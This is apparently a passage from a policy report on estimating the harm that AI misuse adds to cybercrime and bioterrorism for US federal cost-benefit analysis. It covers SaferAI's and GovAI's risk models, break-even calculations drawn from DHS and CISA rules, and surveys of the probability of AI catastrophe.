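The proposal and SaferAI's model overlap more than they first appear to. Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, in which a benchmark score feeds into the factors of each scenario. They simplified theirs to calculate the overall chance of success, and say it can't be used to work out, for example, how failure at one step would change the chances at another. Jackson and colleagues present Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random sampling) as a separate method that typically requires established historical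 data, but SaferAI's model combines it with a network and samples from experts' ranges where data are missing.

Both approaches are limited by the shortage of evidence. In the phishing example, the update depended entirely on the invented figures of 70% and 30%. Jackson and colleagues warn that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products, so feeding more of their reports into a network could make it more confident and less accurate. They also say that society should decide what level of risk is intolerable. A cost-benefit analysis requires the loss in dollars rather than such a limit.

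### Models that outgrow the benchmarks

Once AI can do every task in the benchmarks SaferAI uses, further improvements have no effect on the estimated loss, however much they help attackers. On Cybench, one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 20%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, scored 55% or 60% (Murray and colleagues give both figures).

AISI's range is a more demanding test because the model has to complete a whole attack exercise. An analyst could use results from such ranges instead of Cybench, but experts would then have to judge again, this time what finishing 6 of 10 runs means for the number of criminals and the size of ransoms.

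The benchmarks are also a poor match for some factors. Neither tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, yet the largest rise in SaferAI's results is for amateur email fraud. The simulated experts based that rise on their general view of AI's ability to write personal messages and research victims. They may well be right, but their estimate has little to do with the benchmark score it is supposed to be based on. Murray and colleagues concede that ransom size may also have little connection with either benchmark.

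### Restricted models

All nine scenarios assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that people could still get around the safeguards on leading models. But a misuse baseline has to account for existing safeguards. For example, if a developer gives its strongest model only to selected customers, the capability exists but few criminals can use it.

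Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access. As with novices' share of biological risk, the analyst should apply it only to the increase caused by AI. If full access would multiply losses by *k* and a share *a* of otherwise similar attackers have it, total losses are multiplied by:

1 + *a*(*k* − 1)

If AI gives a threefold uplift and 30% of criminals have access to it, losses are 1.6 times the baseline. Multiplying three by 30% gives 0.9 times the baseline, which is too low because it omits losses from the other 70%, who can still attack without AI.

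But attackers who get access by defeating a company's safeguards or stealing an account are probably more capable than most, and might have caused more harm even without the model. If they account for most of the losses, restricting the model could prevent much less harm than the formula predicts. Access may also spread once an open-weight model becomes as capable.

### How defenders and attackers respond

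Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. This assumption is reasonable for the short term but poor for a forecast of several years. The skills used to find a software flaw can also help a company fix it, and BountyBench tests models on both exploiting and repairing flaws.

In SaferAI's model, a defender has a large advantage because every step of the attack has to work. If AI raises the chance of a successful attack from 6.4% to 11%, a defence that halves the chance of success at any one step lowers the overall chance to 5.5%, which is below the original 6.4%. Better defences would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. The misuse baseline could then be lower than the pre-AI rate, even while AI is helping criminals.

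Whether this happens depends on how quickly ordinary companies install security fixes. According to British government figures in the SaferAI appendix, 10% of devices may still lack a fix four months after its release. AI could write a fix in minutes without shortening that delay, unless it also helped companies install it. The ransomware scenario covers firms with 75 to 250 employees, which often have few security staff.

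Attackers also have limited staff time, which is the basis for the estimate of 150 attempts a year. An average attempt takes one person four or five days, and only some members of a ten-person group carry out attacks. Potential victims are plentiful, so the number of attempts could rise a lot if AI does most of the labour.

If AI really saved 80–90% of the human work in GTG-1002's campaign, the same people could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The simulated experts estimated that AI raised the number of attempts by only about 8%. The extortionist attacked 17 organisations in a month, while SaferAI's ten-person group has about 13 successes in a year. The 8% could therefore be far too low, although one person's best month is a poor guide to the average and his attacks were of a different kind.

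Attempts also might not rise that much. Anthropic's 80–90% figure is a share of tactical work, not necessarily of hours, and people still had to supervise. The simulated experts cited a lack of infrastructure and the greater risk of getting caught. Criminals also have to negotiate with each victim, and only about 30% of victims pay. Chainalysis figures cited by Murray and colleagues show that ransom payments fell from more than $1 billion in 2023 to $813 million in 2024, while AI was improving quickly. More attacks may not bring in proportionally more money, though each successful attack still leaves the victim with recovery costs.

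### From ordinary crime to catastrophe

SaferAI's ransomware scenario, with 128 successful attacks a year and an average loss of $0.8 million, contains nothing close to a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues report that the AI company xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. All the attacks in the scenario together cost about a tenth of that dollar amount in a typical year.

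None of SaferAI's nine scenarios centers on malware that spreads by itself from one company to the next, as NotPetya did. A study of ransomware against small firms can't show whether AI would make another NotPetya more likely, because the attackers, their aims and the way the damage spreads all differ.

The missing events could make up most of the total. One version of the earlier illustration of heavy-tailed losses had a 0.5% annual chance of an attack costing more than $100 billion. If each such attack cost exactly $100 billion, doubling that chance to 1% would add $500 million to the expected annual loss. Doubling the ransomware losses SaferAI estimated would add only $102 million.

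Murray and colleagues asked experts for a range around the average loss. They recognise that it is hard to elicit the size of a rare disaster this way, and they recommend modelling the extremes separately. The most useful starting point is probably the scenario of sabotage against a multi-state power company, in which about a million customers lose power and direct losses reach billions of dollars. The simulated experts thought that late-2025 AI couldn't meaningfully help with the most sophisticated part of the attack, but that AI able to saturate the benchmarks probably could. The risk might therefore change little for several generations of models and then rise sharply, and nobody could predict that rise from the losses to ordinary crime in the years before it.

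Models of ordinary cybercrime can still help estimate catastrophic losses if AI affects both in the same way. If AI doubled the number of attacks of every size, the rate of catastrophes would double too. But AI might mainly help amateurs commit small frauds, which would raise total losses and leave the largest attacks as rare as before. Or it might mainly help a few skilled groups cause larger disasters, while hardly changing the number of complaints to the FBI. An agency that wants to include catastrophic cyber losses in its baseline needs separate evidence about the attackers who could cause them.

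## Using the estimates in a federal regulatory analysis

An agency that doesn't know how much harm its rule would prevent can use break-even analysis to calculate how much the rule must prevent to be worth its cost. For example, on GovAI's estimates, a rule that costs $1 billion a year and is meant to reduce AI-enabled bioterrorism would break even if it prevented about 1% of the deaths that AI adds worldwide. If the agency counted only deaths in the United States, the rule would have to prevent about 23% of them.

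### Passports and terrorism

After Congress passed an intelligence reform law in 2004, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed that US citizens show a passport or similar document when returning by land from Canada or Mexico. The main benefit would be fewer terrorist attacks, but nobody could measure how many fewer. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, calculated the break-even point instead:

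required risk reduction = annual cost of the rule ÷ expected annual loss without the rule

The loss estimate came from a model that Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. It covers dozens of kinds of attack on several thousand American targets, with probabilities supplied by experts. The model gave an average of 450 deaths, more than 8,000 injuries and $1.3 billion in property losses a year. The total annual loss was between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion, depending on the dollar values assigned to deaths and injuries. The rule would cost about $360 million a year, so it had to prevent 7% to 13% of the loss to break even. Willis and LaTourrette (2008) published the same figures in a peer-reviewed version.

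Halving or doubling the risk widened the range to between 3.5% and 26%, and using the lowest casualty values raised the upper end to 35%. The error could have been larger than these tests allowed for. An average of 450 deaths a year is equivalent to an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 every six or seven years. The United States has had no such attack since, so the model probably overestimated the risk, unless most of its expected deaths came from much larger and rarer attacks. But it also left out some losses, such as wider economic damage and injuries to people who were not at work. If the true loss was a tenth of the estimate, the required reduction was 69% to 133%. A figure above 100% means that a rule's costs would exceed its benefits even if it prevented every attack.

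LaTourrette and Willis also divided the rule's annual cost by the loss from a single disaster. In the model, a nuclear detonation would cause an average loss of $42 billion. At the $425 million cost they used here, the rule would break even by preventing one detonation every 100 years. At $360 million, it would have to prevent one every 117 years. This version is easy to understand but leaves out how likely the disaster is. If terrorists would set off a nuclear bomb only once in 1,000 years without the rule, no rule could prevent one every 100 years.

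### A cyber rule with no dollar benefits

In 2022 Congress ordered the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would cover about 316,000 organisations and cost $244.6 million a year. CISA described benefits such as earlier warnings and faster repairs but did not quantify them. It considered a break-even analysis but published no result. It also asked the public how many serious incidents to expect and how much early warning would help.

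CISA already had enough data for a rough answer. It had sponsored a study of 1,893 incidents between 2012 and 2021, and dividing the rule's cost by the study's loss figures gives:

| Loss per incident | Incidents the rule must prevent each year |
|---|---|
| $266,000 (typical) | 920 |
| $25 million (average) | 10 |
| $52 million (95th percentile) | 5 |

The average is nearly 100 times the typical loss because a few incidents were enormous. The recorded incidents cost about $4.7 billion a year in total, so the rule would have to prevent about 5% of that. The true share could be lower because many incidents never reach such a database, or higher because some of the recorded victims would fall outside the rule.

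CISA noted that DHS had used break-even analysis for rare, catastrophic events, whereas this rule concerned far more common ones. But a higher frequency makes the calculation easier. The harder part is estimating how many attacks a reporting rule prevents, because the rule works indirectly, through what other organisations do with the information. A published break-even figure would have given commenters a specific claim to challenge. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom CISA quotes, recommends the method because it makes an agency specify which assumptions would justify the rule.

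CISA has yet to show what it will do in the final rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025) reported that CISA had moved the rule from October 2025 to May 2026. The rule was still pending in August 2026, according to Paubox's *Industry groups push CISA to narrow cyber incident reporting rule*.

### When attackers adapt

DHS has also tried to model biological attacks directly, with poor results. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reviewed the department's 2006 assessment. The reviewers found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. They also criticised the assessment's lack of transparency and advised against using its framework for biological, chemical or radioactive threats.

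The most basic criticism was of how DHS modeled terrorists' choices. DHS had used an event tree, a diagram of possible sequences of events with a probability on each branch. Engineers developed event trees to study equipment failures, which aren't deliberate. Terrorists choose their attacks, but according to the National Academies, of which the Council is part, DHS treated their decisions as random events whose probabilities didn't depend on how much damage an attack would do.

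A regulator can overestimate a rule's benefit by assuming that attackers won't switch methods. Suppose attackers make one attempt a year, each success costs $100 million, and they can choose between two methods. Method A works 10% of the time and method B 8%, so they always choose A, and the expected loss is $10 million a year. A rule then halves A's success rate to 5%. An analyst who assumes that attackers will keep using A predicts a loss of $5 million a year. But if they switch to B, the expected loss is $8 million, and the rule has prevented 20% of the harm instead of 50%.

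Gerald Brown and Anthony Cox, who served on the review committee, took the objection further in a 2011 article, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They argue that attackers research their options and may learn things that the defender's experts don't know, so even unbiased, well-calibrated experts can give the wrong probabilities for what attackers will do. They recommend defences that would work reasonably well against a range of choices attackers might make.

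In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS promised to adopt the recommendations that it found credible and substantiated, but it complained in a technical reply that some went far beyond a review of methods. To answer the committee's objection to subjective probabilities of attack, DHS attached a poll of risk and decision analysts by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. In 2010, Ezell, von Winterfeldt and their colleagues argued that no single method was likely to be enough for analyzing terrorism risk. GovAI similarly concludes from the wider debate that analysts should keep their models simple, discuss the threat in words as well as numbers, and consult a representative range of experts.

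Brown and Cox's objection applies more to estimates of what a rule would achieve than to baselines. Past attack rates already reflect attackers' adaptation to the defences of the time, but those rates no longer apply once a rule makes one method harder. Break-even analysis does not require predicting how attackers will respond, because the reduction it calls for is counted after they have switched methods. The agency still has to argue that its rule would achieve that reduction. It also has to define the loss broadly enough to include the methods attackers might switch to, as LaTourrette and Willis did by including thousands of targets.

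### Putting a value on GovAI's deaths

In GovAI's main scenario, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. An agency would convert these deaths to dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, 12,000 deaths cost $105 billion a year, close to GovAI's rounded figure of $100 billion. A rule costing $1 billion a year would break even if it prevented 0.95% of these deaths.

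The 2003 edition of Circular A-4, which governs these analyses, sets no single value for a statistical life but notes that most estimates fall between $1 million and $10 million. LaTourrette and Willis used $3 million and $6 million, which reflected the usual assumptions at the Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency. By 2023 the Department of Transportation was using $13.2 million, which would raise the cost of the 12,000 deaths to $158 billion. Most of these values come from studies of ordinary dangers, such as accidents at work. LaTourrette and Willis knew of no accepted study of what people would pay to avoid injuries from terrorism, but suspected that they would pay more than to avoid ordinary dangers.

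Who counts matters much more than the value per death. GovAI's deaths are worldwide, but under the 2003 circular an agency should focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents, and report effects abroad separately. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population. If it had the same share of the deaths, AI would add 504 American deaths a year, worth $4.4 billion. The table shows what a $1 billion rule would have to achieve under three estimates of the added deaths:

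| Estimate | Added deaths worldwide | Share the rule must prevent | Added US deaths | Share the rule must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' medians | 6,000 | 1.9% | 252 | 45% |
| GovAI's medians | 12,000 | 1.0% | 504 | 23% |
| Approximate means | 50,000 | 0.2% | 2,100 | 5% |

The means are probably the best guide, although they are rough and depend heavily on the worst and least certain outcomes. An agency that used the medians would make the rule too hard to justify.

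The population share of 4.2% is also only a starting point. The United States accounted for about a sixth of the COVID-19 deaths reported to the World Health Organization, although many other countries counted theirs less fully. If a sixth of GovAI's 12,000 deaths were American, the required share would fall from 23% to about 6%. The American share of deaths could also be higher than 4.2% if attackers released a virus in the United States, or lower if good medical care saved more people there.

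Foreign deaths still matter when an agency limits its count to Americans. They make up about 96% of the total in GovAI's scenario, so an agency that mentioned them only in a footnote would leave out most of the harm. The circular allows the agency to report them on a separate line, and the President or Congress can decide how much weight they deserve.

### What the rule could actually prevent

In GovAI's scenario, a rule that undid all of AI's effect could save at most $4.4 billion, and existing safeguards may already have prevented part of that harm. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost‐Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, handle the same problem by judging three aircraft security measures, including air marshals, together with all the other layers of protection. A new cockpit door lock adds less protection if passengers, crew and marshals would often stop the hijacker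 anyway.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert thought that DNA screening and well-protected proprietary models would together remove about 90% of the risk added by AI. If both were already in place, only about $440 million of the American harm would remain, so a $1 billion rule could not break even on American deaths. With the approximate mean instead of the median, $1.8 billion would remain, and the rule would have to prevent 54% of it to break even. In practice the protection is incomplete, so the agency needs to estimate how well current safeguards work before estimating what new ones would add.

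Some attackers would also switch to models outside the rule, such as foreign ones or open-weight models that they had already downloaded. Suppose the rule covers the models responsible for 70% of the added harm and blocks 60% of their misuse, but half of the attackers it blocks find an equally useful model elsewhere. The overall reduction is:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%

That reduction is slightly below the 23% the rule needs to pass under GovAI's medians. If only a fifth of blocked attackers switched, the reduction would be 34% and the rule would pass. An agency could fairly easily defend the first two numbers with tests of the safeguards and data on which models people use. The share of blocked attackers who would switch is much harder to estimate, and it could change within months if a capable open-weight model came out.

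An agency usually compares costs and benefits over several years, so it matters when the risk arises. LaTourrette and Willis held the terrorism risk constant for ten years because they found little basis for predicting a trend. That would be hard to defend for AI, because GovAI's scenario depends on AI passing particular tests. If AI first passed them in the sixth year, a rule that began now would have five years of costs before the benefits started. The agency would also discount later benefits, and the 2003 circular's standard rates are 3% and 7% a year. (CISA used 2%, the default in the 2023 edition.) With GovAI's medians, the required share of American deaths in years six to ten would rise from 23% to 49% at the 3% rate and 54% at the 7% rate.

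AI might also never reach that level, or might go well beyond it. The agency should therefore weight several levels of capability by their probabilities, and include a later start date among its options. Waiting would save several years of costs, but would be risky if capabilities arrived sooner than expected or if companies needed time to comply.

### Deaths and dollars

An analyst could convert biological deaths to dollars, add cyber losses, and compare the total with the rule's cost. But publishing only the total would hide how much of the uncertainty comes from the biological estimate. In SaferAI's scenario of ransomware against smaller firms, a doubling of losses would add $102 million a year. An error of just 20% in the $4.4 billion biological figure would be almost nine times as large, and that figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

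The dollar estimates also cover different losses. A biological estimate based on the value of a statistical life covers deaths but not lost work, medical care or closed schools. The ransomware figure covers recovery costs and ransoms but no deaths, even though an attack on a hospital could kill patients. The circular also separates costs, which use up resources, from transfers, which move wealth from one person to another, so an analyst must decide whether to count money that goes to criminals as a cost or a transfer. This choice has a modest effect on SaferAI's scenario, where ransoms make up about a fifth of the loss, but a far larger one on the FBI's complaint data, where fraud accounts for 85% of the losses.

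A rule may also affect the two risks differently. Screening DNA orders would do nothing about ransomware, while checking the customers of an AI company might reduce both. Let *a* be the share of the added biological harm that a rule prevents and *b* the share of the added cyber harm. With GovAI's medians, American deaths only and a doubling of SaferAI's ransomware losses, a $1 billion rule breaks even when:

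$4.4 billion × *a* + $0.1 billion × *b* = $1 billion

Even if the rule prevented half of the added ransomware losses, it would still have to prevent more than 21% of the biological harm. But SaferAI's human experts gave a much higher estimate of the rise in losses than its language models produced. If losses rose twentyfold, preventing half of the added $1.9 billion would nearly cover the rule's cost, even if the rule saved no lives. A reader who saw only the total couldn't tell which case the agency relied on.

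### Reporting the uncertainty

Under the 2003 circular, an agency must do a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for any rule with annual effects of $1 billion or more. Where it can, it should give probability distributions for benefits and costs, and it may use expert elicitation, such as a Delphi study, where data are missing. If the science is too uncertain for probabilities, the agency can present several plausible scenarios instead. It should also use break-even analysis when benefits it can't quantify are likely to matter.

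CISA's proposal also attributes to the 2003 text a passage that recommends break-even analysis for changes in the probability of a catastrophe. The wording seems to come from the 2023 edition, which OMB has withdrawn, so an agency shouldn't cite the passage as current guidance. The 2003 text's general advice on break-even analysis is enough to support the method.

The circular also lets agencies consider waiting for better evidence. A laboratory trial with 860 participants, large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success from 5% to 10%, would cost roughly $11 million if its cost per participant matched that of the 2025 trial. That is about 1% of the rule's annual cost. However, the trial would narrow only the estimate of laboratory success, and newer models would soon make its results out of date.

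An agency enters a primary, a low and a high estimate in the standard accounting statement. CISA entered no numbers for the benefits of its reporting rule, and a single number for an AI rule would be almost as unhelpful. The table below is one way to give more information. It again assumes a rule costing $1 billion a year, and it grades the evidence A for outcomes that someone has counted directly, B for a mixture of data and judgement, and C for estimates that rest mostly on judgement.

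| Harm added by AI | Estimates per year | Evidence | Share the rule must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths from epidemics, no new safeguards | $2.2 billion to $18 billion | C | 5% to 45% |
| US deaths from epidemics, safeguards already removing 90% | $0.2 billion to $1.8 billion | C | 54% to impossible |
| Deaths from epidemics in other countries | 5,700 to 48,000 deaths | C | Reported separately |
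| Ransomware against smaller firms, worldwide | $0.1 billion to $1.9 billion | B for losses without AI, C for uplift | 52% to impossible |
| Very large cyberattacks | No usable estimate | C | Unknown |

The biological ranges run from the reviewers' medians to the approximate means, so they show disagreement about the central estimate and are not credible intervals. GovAI's 90% interval for total deaths with AI help is much wider, 1,200 to 305,000 worldwide. The estimates with and without AI share many errors, so to get an interval for the increase, an agency would have to rerun the model and subtract deaths without AI from deaths with AI in each simulation.

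None of the estimates of AI-added harm gets an A. An agency could raise some of the grades by paying for trials or collecting better incident reports, and CISA's reporting rule might eventually help with the cyber estimates. For very large cyberattacks, the agency should leave the estimate blank instead of entering zero, and state how large the loss would have to be to change the decision. For example, if a rule costing $1 billion a year prevented 10% of the American epidemic deaths in GovAI's median estimate, that benefit would be worth about $440 million a year. To break even, the rule would also have to prevent $560 million a year in cyber losses, equivalent to stopping one $100 billion attack about every 180 years.

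## Comparing misuse estimates with overall probabilities of AI catastrophe

Instead of doing most of these calculations, an agency could start from the overall probability that AI causes a catastrophe by any route. The median answer in the newest large survey of AI researchers was 10%. Unlike a misuse estimate, that figure allows for misalignment and for dangers nobody has modelled. But well-informed people's answers can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and an overall probability doesn't show how much of the risk a particular rule would remove.

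### What forecasters have said

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and 10% replied. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two other versions, also described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, went to randomly chosen respondents. One covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the other added a 100-year limit.

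The median answer to the main question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, probably mostly because people tend to give round numbers. Across all three versions in 2024, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so if one in fifty had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%. The mean for the main question rose by only about two points, from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports for 2023.

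The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gives forecasters more time and asks for their reasons. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and the results came out in 2023. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026, it asked the panel to estimate the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

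*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, asked about smaller catastrophes over a shorter period. The experts rated 24 types of risk separately, over three anonymous rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

| Who answered | Harm | Deadline | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10%, middle half 1% to 25% |
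| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 3%, middle half 0.25% to 12% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 0.38%, middle half near zero to 1% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | Median 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | Median 10% |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

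The table gives 10% three times, each time for a different harm or deadline. The deadline matters because a regulatory analysis needs annual figures. A 10% chance is about 0.14% a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100, but about 1% a year if spread over ten years. The main AI Impacts question has no deadline, so an analyst can't convert its answers to an annual rate.

The time frame of an estimate can also change when people repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which would allow less than half as much time.

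### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government can't use a probability to justify a costly rule unless it can explain where the probability came from. They accept forecasts of human extinction from AI as an academic exercise but object to using them in public policy.

Most risk estimates come from records of similar events, known as a reference class. Car insurers, for example, use the accident records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor think nothing is similar enough to extinction from AI to provide a reference class. Forecasters have tried using the Industrial Revolution and the extinction of animal species, but neither helps to estimate whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine.

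A good theory can make up for missing records. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people might reasonably trust if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They consider the persuasion tournament the best exercise of its kind, but found its participants' written reasons mostly speculative. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

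AI Impacts has a good answer to one version of that last point, that worried people were more likely to take part. In its 2023 survey, researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

The inconsistencies are harder to explain. The 2023 median was 5% for the main question but 10% for a version limited to loss of control, which the main question includes. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed the question, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing among the well-documented problems with expert surveys. In an extreme case from 2023, respondents gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered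 in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%.

### Refusing to give a number

AI Impacts accepts that the answers are unreliable, but argues that every policy depends on some guess about the future, whether or not anyone states it. An unstated guess is easy to work out from the decision. Suppose an agency rejects a $1 billion-a-year rule that it believes would halve the risk of AI killing 10% of Americans, or about 34 million people. At the $8.75 million per death used earlier, those deaths would cost nearly $300 trillion, so the agency is acting as if the annual chance of such a catastrophe is below 1 in 150,000. This is only a rough guide, because economists designed the value of a statistical life for small risks. The agency's implied estimate may be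 right, but the agency has not had to defend it.

The argument shows that an agency can't avoid guessing, but the surveys' guesses could still be bad. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development. Englander replied in a comment on their essay that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also work well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom. Forecasts can't settle much of this disagreement because it is about who has to prove their case.

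*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating a probability also makes forecasters accountable, because other people can then track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher.

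That figure assumes the two forecasters predict different events. If they predict the same events, most of the luck cancels, and the number falls to roughly 100,000. Only about 1,000 of those would need to have a true probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because a correct forecaster would see that result only 5% of the time. But hardly anyone has answered 300 such questions, and skill at predicting bank failures or floods might not carry over to AI.

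### Five tests

A reader can trace more of the reasoning behind a misuse estimate than behind an overall probability of AI catastrophe. GovAI based its number of potential attackers on degree statistics, and its rate of intent on a few historical cases and a judgement. Its estimate of whether a released virus would cause an epidemic depends partly on private conversations, which readers cannot check. AI Impacts publishes thousands of answers but not how each one was derived. LEAP gives more explanation, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its researchers have analysed 1.7 million words of forecasters' reasons. These reasons show what the forecasters were worried about, but usually not how they got from a worry to a number.

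It is also easier to see how new evidence changes a misuse estimate than how it changes an overall probability. A laboratory trial changes the value for laboratory success, and anyone can recalculate the total. When the AI Impacts median rose from 5% to 10%, nobody could tell how much of the rise was due to better AI and how much to a different group of respondents. LEAP's scenarios partly address this problem by showing how forecasts depend on AI progress. If progress is rapid, the median expert's forecast for 2100 is 10% instead of 2%.

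Combining the two scenarios into one forecast would require the probability of each. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had reported a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it had asked what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled that scenario. FRI corrected its wording after critics pointed this out in response to *Introducing LEAP*. An analyst who multiplied 23% by 10% would be treating a prediction about the panel's opinions as the probability of rapid progress.

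Informed people disagree widely about both kinds of estimate. In the persuasion tournament, a fairly worried expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster gave estimates at least a factor of 100 apart. The institute later brought together 22 forecasters and experts, chosen because they disagreed, for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a 250-fold gap between a sceptical group, at 0.1%, and a concerned group, at 25%. Misuse estimates do not clearly agree more closely. GovAI's reviewers gave an interval of 550 to 250,000 deaths a year with AI help, even after reading the same draft.

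*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median matched the researchers' latest one, but this is poor confirmation because the models learned from what people had written about the subject. Estimates also depend on which people are asked. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of about 50% to a similar question.

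Forecasts of ordinary cybercrime can be checked within a year or two. The median LEAP expert expected losses reported to the FBI in 2026 to be $25 billion if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. Some forecasts of AI's abilities are as easy to check. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours.

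Neither result would confirm an estimate of catastrophe. Checking GovAI's epidemic rate could take centuries, and no one could check a forecast of extinction after an extinction. titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that past data, including records of terrorism, are unreliable for the extreme events that matter most. This criticism also applies to misuse estimates. Only the cyber estimates have a large reference class, and even that contains no attack costing more than $100 billion.

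A misuse estimate is useful for assessing a rule aimed at criminals, but it may leave out most of what forecasters expect to go wrong. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, and they mentioned deliberate weaponisation less often.

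An overall probability covers all of these, but it may already factor in the chance that the rule is adopted. The same panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict a model's release on safety grounds by 2030. A forecaster who thinks the risk is 2% without a rule and 1% with it, and considers both futures equally likely, would report 1.5%. An agency that used 1.5% as its no-action baseline would underestimate both the risk without the rule and the rule's benefit.

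### When multiplication hides guesses

GovAI's model multiplies six factors, three of which have a low rating for evidence: laboratory success, intent and escalation. Data on graduates and past epidemics can make the product look like a measurement, but they can't make those three guesses any more certain.

The range around the result also depends on whether the errors in the factors are related. An expert who is too pessimistic about laboratory success may be too pessimistic about intent as well. Suppose a model has six factors, each with a 90% interval running from a third of its central value to three times that value. If uncertainty about each factor is lognormal, the results are:

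| Correlation between any two errors | Upper end of the 90% interval for the product | Mean of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 times the median | 4 times the median |
| 0.2 | 45 times the median | 15 times the median |
| 0.5 | 150 times the median | 110 times the median |

Even a modest correlation nearly quadruples the mean. The last row is too extreme for real factors, since a probability can't exceed one. Still, an analyst who assumes the errors are unrelated could easily report too narrow a range and too low a mean.

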